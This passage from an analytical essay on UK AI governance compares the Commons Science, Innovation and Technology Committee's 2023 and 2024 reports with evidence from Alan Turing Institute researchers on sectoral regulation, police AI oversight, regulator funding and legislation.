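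Policing is unusual because officers can stop and arrest people, so the conclusion may not apply to every sector. But Birtwistle thought education might have the same problem of divided oversight. Baroness Hamwee similarly said that her Lords committee had looked mainly at policing because the evidence led there, but that its report's recommendations had "wider application" (Hansard, *Technology Rules*, 2022).

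### The regulators that were better prepared

Some regulators were in a much stronger position. The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee questioned the four members of the DRCF on 25 October 2023, in a session published as *Governance of artificial intelligence* (2023). Dame Melanie Dawes appeared for Ofcom, Will Hayter for the CMA, John Edwards for the ICO and Jessica Rusu for the FCA, along with the DRCF's chief executive, Kate Jones.

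Holden had told peers a week earlier that the same four were particularly advanced. She quoted the ICO's view that laws protecting people's rights already "apply to generative AI as an emerging technology", and gave the example of its preliminary enforcement notice against Snap over a chatbot. In a set of regulators' answers published by the UK government, the advertising regulator, a smaller body, described itself as "appropriately resourced" and said that it worked closely with the DRCF. But it also said that it was still in the "relative foothills" of seeing AI used in advertising, so it had had little chance to find out whether its resources were sufficient.

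These examples show that the white paper's approach could work where a regulator had money, staff and a clear remit. They give less reason to expect it to work for the other 90 or so regulators. After regulators published their plans for AI in 2024, techUK warned that some would struggle to develop full plans on top of their existing duties. It suggested that regulators could share experts and computing power if the government would not increase their funding. This is much the same idea as the Institute's hub.

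### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Coordination has improved most clearly among the regulators that were already ahead. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) ran a pilot service, the AI and Digital Hub, that gave innovators free, informal advice from several regulators at once. In October 2025 the forum reported that the service offered significant value to both innovators and regulators, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *DRCF AI and Digital Hub pilot report* (2025). Burges Salmon's *Cross-regulatory innovation support for AI* reports that a query had to involve at least two of the forum's members to qualify, and that the pilot built regulators' capacity and prompted "cultural change". This was the forum's assessment of its own project, and investigating unwilling firms is harder than advising those that ask for help. The DRCF has also described how its members govern their own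 use of generative AI, which is the other half of the readiness problem that the Institute studied in 2022.

The Institute had said it was turning the 2022 study into a self-assessment tool for regulators in general, and *The AI Regulatory Capability Framework and Self-Assessment Tool* appears to be the result. A regulator can use it to rate its capability as a whole, at each stage of regulation or for individual activities. This may help regulators make more precise requests for money, but those requests would still need to be funded. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, a joint paper written to inform a planned AI bill, supported the sector-based approach but concluded that existing regulators needed "significantly increased funding, AI expertise and powers".

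In policing, funding for AI has come before the powers to regulate it. A government answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Police* mentions £50 million for police AI since the 2024 election and plans for another £115 million over three years, including a National Centre for AI in Policing. The centre is meant to roll out AI and ensure that forces use it responsibly, two tasks that may conflict. Liberty's *Predictive policing* welcomed the expertise of the new body, Police.AI, but argued that it needed the power to regulate. The Police Foundation's *Policing and AI* (2025) had recommended a national ethical framework and a National Police Technology Ethics Commission.

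In a written answer of 18 February 2026, the Home Office minister Sarah Jones said that ethical decisions about AI were the responsibility of chief constables and the heads of law enforcement agencies (Jones 2026, *Law and Order*). A covenant gave forces principles to follow, alongside existing law, published guidance and local ethics arrangements. The West Midlands Police Ethics Panel's *West Midlands Police Data, Technology and Operational Ethics Panel Annual Report 2024/25* describes how one such arrangement reviewed language models and predictive tools. This is very close to the system Oswald had criticised in 2023, which set general principles and left each force to decide for itself.

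Oswald has continued to press for changes to the law with colleagues on PROBabLE Futures, a research project about AI in policing and justice. PROBabLE Futures (2025) accepted that regulators in each field should take the lead but wanted rules across all fields to protect human rights. By February 2026 the Home Office was consulting on a legal framework for police use of biometrics. The project's response, *Government consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use* (2026), argued that the framework should also cover the bulk personal data on which live facial recognition depends. The Investigatory Powers Act already regulates how the intelligence agencies hold such datasets, and the researchers saw "no valid argument" against extending those provisions to the police.

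## How the committee's two reports treated these views

The committee did not cite Leslie's or Oswald's evidence in the main text or footnotes of either report. Their names appear only in the lists of witnesses and written evidence at the end. Even so, the committee reached several conclusions close to those of the Institute and its researchers, and successive governments accepted some of them.

### Whose evidence the committee cited

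The interim report of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee uses the name Turing in only one place before the closing lists, in reference to Alan Turing's 1950 question about whether machines can think. The committee cited four answers from the panel on which Oswald sat, all given by Birtwistle. In the passage on regulators' capacity, it quoted Birtwistle alongside Nigel Shadbolt, an Oxford computer scientist, who had said regulators were still trying to understand what technical skills they needed.

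Oswald's absence is most noticeable in the pages on facial recognition. The committee took its figures from Chiswick, who said the Metropolitan Police had used live facial recognition six times in 2023, with four correct alerts, no false ones and two arrests. It then reported a dispute about bias, in which Tony Mansfield of the National Physical Laboratory believed the police did not use the settings at which the software became biased. The campaign group Big Brother Watch replied that the force had often used such settings, going as low as 0.55 in 2017 and 2018. The committee did not say who was right or recommend who should oversee police technology, although Oswald had answered the question of oversight directly.

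In its final report, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee named the Alan Turing Institute once, in paragraph 128, as one of the three organisations behind the AI Standards Hub. The footnote refers to the National Audit Office and the hub's website. This time the committee cited nothing from Oswald's panel.

The lack of a citation is weak evidence that the committee ignored a submission. The interim report cited 26 written submissions, about a quarter of those the committee had published, and the final report cited only ten, four of them from members of the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). Most people who wrote to the committee were therefore treated the same way as Leslie and Oswald. By contrast, the interim report cited the Ada Lovelace Institute's written evidence three times, in addition to Birtwistle's answers. The institute had written in its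 own name, and Birtwistle had spoken about the regulatory system as a whole as well as policing.

### The conclusions side by side

The table compares the main conclusions on regulation. Its second column combines the Institute's written response to the Lords, its 2022 study, Ostmann's oral evidence and Leslie's remarks, so it does not describe any one person's opinion.

| Question | The Institute and its researchers | Interim report, August 2023 | Final report, May 2024 |
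|---|---|---|---|
| Sectoral approach | Keep existing regulators, but add some obligations on developers | A sensible start, because new bodies take time to set up | Keep relying on regulators, whose success depends on powers, coordination and money |
| Central coordination | An independent centre that can resolve conflicts | A stronger central function may be necessary | A steering committee that can guide regulators and, where necessary, direct them |
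| Capacity and powers | A shared hub for skills, and easier sharing of information | A gap analysis of resources, capacity and powers | Publish the gap analysis, and find more money, perhaps through an industry levy |
| Legislation | Put the five principles on a statutory footing | A focused AI bill in the session starting in November 2023 | Be ready to legislate, define the triggers and report to Parliament every quarter |

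The committee and the Institute supported existing regulators for different reasons. Ostmann's argument was about context, while the committee's was mainly that setting up a new regulator takes time, so a sectoral approach made sense "at least initially". That argument gets weaker every year, since a country that starts early enough can build a new body. But the committee did not reopen the question in 2024. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's news release for the final report, *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*, simply called the sectoral approach right.

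### Where the committee went further

The committee was firmer than the Institute about when to legislate, and gave ministers a deadline in its interim report. It calculated that if they missed the session beginning in November 2023, the general election would probably delay any new law until late 2025. It feared that the European Union's AI Act could by then have become the standard that companies followed everywhere.

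The committee also wanted the centre to have more explicit authority. In February 2024 the government had promised a steering committee where officials and key regulators would exchange knowledge and coordinate. The MPs wanted this body to be able to issue "direction" where regulators' remits overlapped, which none of the white paper's central functions could do. They asked for the gap analysis to propose joint investigations, simpler referrals between regulators and more information sharing. Ostmann had told peers about problems with information sharing seven months earlier.

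The final report also recommended that developers and deployers summarise what they had done about bias in their training data, and publish figures on bias in their systems' outputs, much as companies publish figures on pay gaps. These recommendations are close to the transparency requirements that Ostmann had favoured.

The committee also recommended that the government and regulators require independent testing before anyone deploys an AI tool. In policing, this would address Oswald's complaint about unchecked claims for weapons detection. The recommendation covers every AI tool, so regulators would have to decide how much testing low-risk tools such as spam filters need.

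### Where it stopped short

The proposed steering committee would have included government representatives, so it would not have been independent in the way the Institute wanted. The MPs insisted that it respect the independence of regulators, but this would not have protected the steering committee itself from ministers' influence.

The committee was vaguer about liability than the Institute and Leslie, who had focused on the producers of large base models. It said that nobody who "uses AI to inflict harm" should escape the consequences, and explicitly included developers. It wanted guidance on existing law, with new statutory rules where appropriate. But a developer that labels its data carelessly is not obviously using AI to inflict harm, so the recommendation does not settle the Institute's main concern.

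Leslie's other concern was the power of a few large companies. Members shared this concern and thought the leading developers' position was arguably bad for competition. They wanted the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) to use its existing powers, including fines and changes to proposed mergers. The common-law duties Leslie had in mind would apply to a dominant company even if it had not broken competition law.

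The committee moved away from Leslie's approach on transparency. Its interim report had quoted Shadbolt, who thought it "a counsel of despair" to assume that future models would be black boxes, meaning systems whose reasoning nobody can follow. Nine months later, members accepted that some models would remain unexplainable and told regulators to put testing outputs first. A company can still document who approved a system and what data it used, as Leslie later urged, even if nobody can trace how the model reached an answer. However, someone who wants to challenge a refused loan needs the reasons for that refusal, which a good average score in testing does not provide. Members did want trained people to review such decisions and the people affected to have a right to challenge them.

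The committee gave policing less attention than Oswald had asked for. It recommended that sectoral regulators publish guidance on balancing privacy against the benefits of AI, and that they punish or prohibit uses that fail to strike that balance. These measures, though strong, would not settle who was in charge of police technology, which was the gap Oswald had described. The committee also wanted the algorithmic transparency recording standard to become compulsory from January 2025 for all public bodies sponsored by government departments. Oswald had wanted every police force to use the standard, but this requirement probably would not cover them.

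On legislation generally, the committee asked for less in 2024 than in 2023. It no longer called for an immediate bill or repeated the case for a due regard duty. Instead, it said the next government should "stand ready" to legislate if the existing approach failed. It asked ministers to name the criteria that would trigger a bill, such as a model's performance or the computing power used to train it, and to report every quarter on whether AI had met them. The government's tests, published in February 2024, depended on whether it was "sufficiently confident" in voluntary measures, which is much harder for an outsider to check.

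### The sum on the £10 million fund

The committee used a striking comparison to argue that the government's £10 million for regulators was too little. It supposed that the 14 regulators whom ministers had asked to publish their plans for AI would share the money equally:

- £10 million ÷ 14 = about £714,000 each.
- Microsoft's annual turnover in the UK was about £8.4 billion, working back from the committee's percentage.
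- £714,000 ÷ £8.4 billion = 0.000085, or 0.0085%.

The arithmetic is correct, but dividing the £10 million fund by 14 makes a small percentage 14 times smaller. The whole fund is about 0.12% of the same turnover. Microsoft also earns much of its revenue from products that have little to do with AI regulation. Its sales show that it could outspend a regulator, which would matter if the two went to court, but they do not show how much money a regulator needs.

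If the money were split equally among 14 regulators, and a specialist cost £100,000 a year including overheads (a round figure for illustration), each regulator could pay for seven specialists for one year. That could matter a great deal to a small regulator and hardly at all to a large one. The other 80 or so regulators would get nothing. Birtwistle had given the committee a better comparison, based on the revenues of other regulators, but neither report used those figures.

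The committee's conclusion that the fund was "clearly insufficient" is still reasonable. Besides the Microsoft sum, the MPs cited the Committee on Standards in Public Life, which had heard from regulators that tight budgets limited how fast they could respond to AI. They also cited a Lords committee, which worried that some regulators could not properly carry out even their existing functions. However, the four DRCF members had all told the MPs that they were well placed. The Institute's 2022 interviews with regulators of different sizes would have suited this passage well.

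The committee went beyond the Institute's cautious written comments on funding by calling the fund inadequate and suggesting a levy on industry. Ofcom already charges fees to the companies it regulates, but the Treasury caps its total spending, so a levy would be of little use to it unless the Treasury also raised the cap. Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, told members that the cap had been flat in cash terms for many years and that the regulator would need new resources if ministers asked it to do more on AI.

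### Why agreement does not show influence

The table does not establish that the Institute persuaded the committee, and the dates rule out some of the possible influence. Members agreed the interim report on 19 July 2023, before the Institute sent its written response to the Lords and before Ostmann gave evidence there. Leslie had spoken to the all-party group in June, and Metcalfe, who co-chaired that group, attended the meeting where members agreed the report. Leslie's ideas may have reached the committee that way, but nothing in the report shows that they did.

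Other witnesses had made most of the same points. Holden suggested an expanded version of the DRCF, and the information company RELX wanted every regulator likely to issue rules on AI to work through the forum. Birtwistle argued for investment in regulators' skills. The gap analysis was partly the government's own idea, because the white paper had already listed it among the central functions. The committee added an explicit question about whether regulators needed new powers.

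The Institute may have influenced the committee indirectly through the government's white paper, which cited the Institute's 2022 study of regulators. The committee quoted the white paper on some regulators' limited capacity, so the Institute's research could have reached members without their knowing its source. The Lords inquiry into large language models is a less likely channel. Members cited the Lords' report twice in 2024, on how poorly people understand the models and on open-source software, but not on who should regulate the models.

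### The government's replies

The government's first reply, in November 2023, rejected the call for a bill. Ministers said that "rather than rushing to legislate" they wanted to learn about models' capabilities and risks while considering what to do. On coordination, however, the government was setting up a central function to deal with AI risk, according to the law firm Bristows' *AI Governance Update*.

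Michelle Donelan, the Secretary of State, told the committee on 13 December 2023 that every government would "have to legislate eventually", but that acting too soon could stifle innovation. She said there would be no AI bill before the election. Computer Weekly reported that, in the meantime, the government would concentrate on safety research and on building up regulators' capacity. The size of the later £10 million fund therefore mattered more, because ministers were offering this capacity partly as an alternative to legislation.

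The committee had more success in February 2024, when the government responded to the white paper consultation by promising to review gaps in regulators' powers and remits, as members had recommended. Greg Clark welcomed the promise, though the title of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's announcement, *AI regulatory gap analysis a welcome first step*, described it only as a first step. But in their final report in May, members warned that no time remained to update any regulator's powers before the election, and that this could undermine the whole approach. They asked the next government to publish the analysis as soon as practicable and to legislate quickly if it found gaps.

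The five members at the meeting that agreed the final report were all Conservatives, so the criticism of the £10 million came from MPs in the governing party. Labour won the election in July 2024, and the committee published the new Labour government's reply on 10 January 2025, more than seven months after the report.

The new government was much more willing to legislate. SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025) records that ministers agreed with the committee that AI-specific legislation was needed, and promised to consult shortly on binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models. They also said they would help regulators write guidance for their own sectors, partly through a new Regulatory Innovation Office. A&O Shearman's *UK Government response to report on governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025)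 adds that the consultation would cover how the law should define the models it applied to.

This agreement was only partial. In 2023 the committee had asked for a bill, but the only provision it specified was a duty on regulators to have due regard to the principles. In 2024 it had recommended legislation only if the existing approach proved insufficient. The government was now proposing duties on a small number of developers. This proposal is closer to the Institute's argument that regulation should cover the base model, although the Institute was concerned with ordinary faults such as poor labelling, which also occur in much less powerful models.

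The January 2025 reply committed ministers to a consultation, with a bill to follow. It is evidence of their intentions at that date, but it does not establish that an AI act was in force or that the government had published the gap analysis by late 2026.
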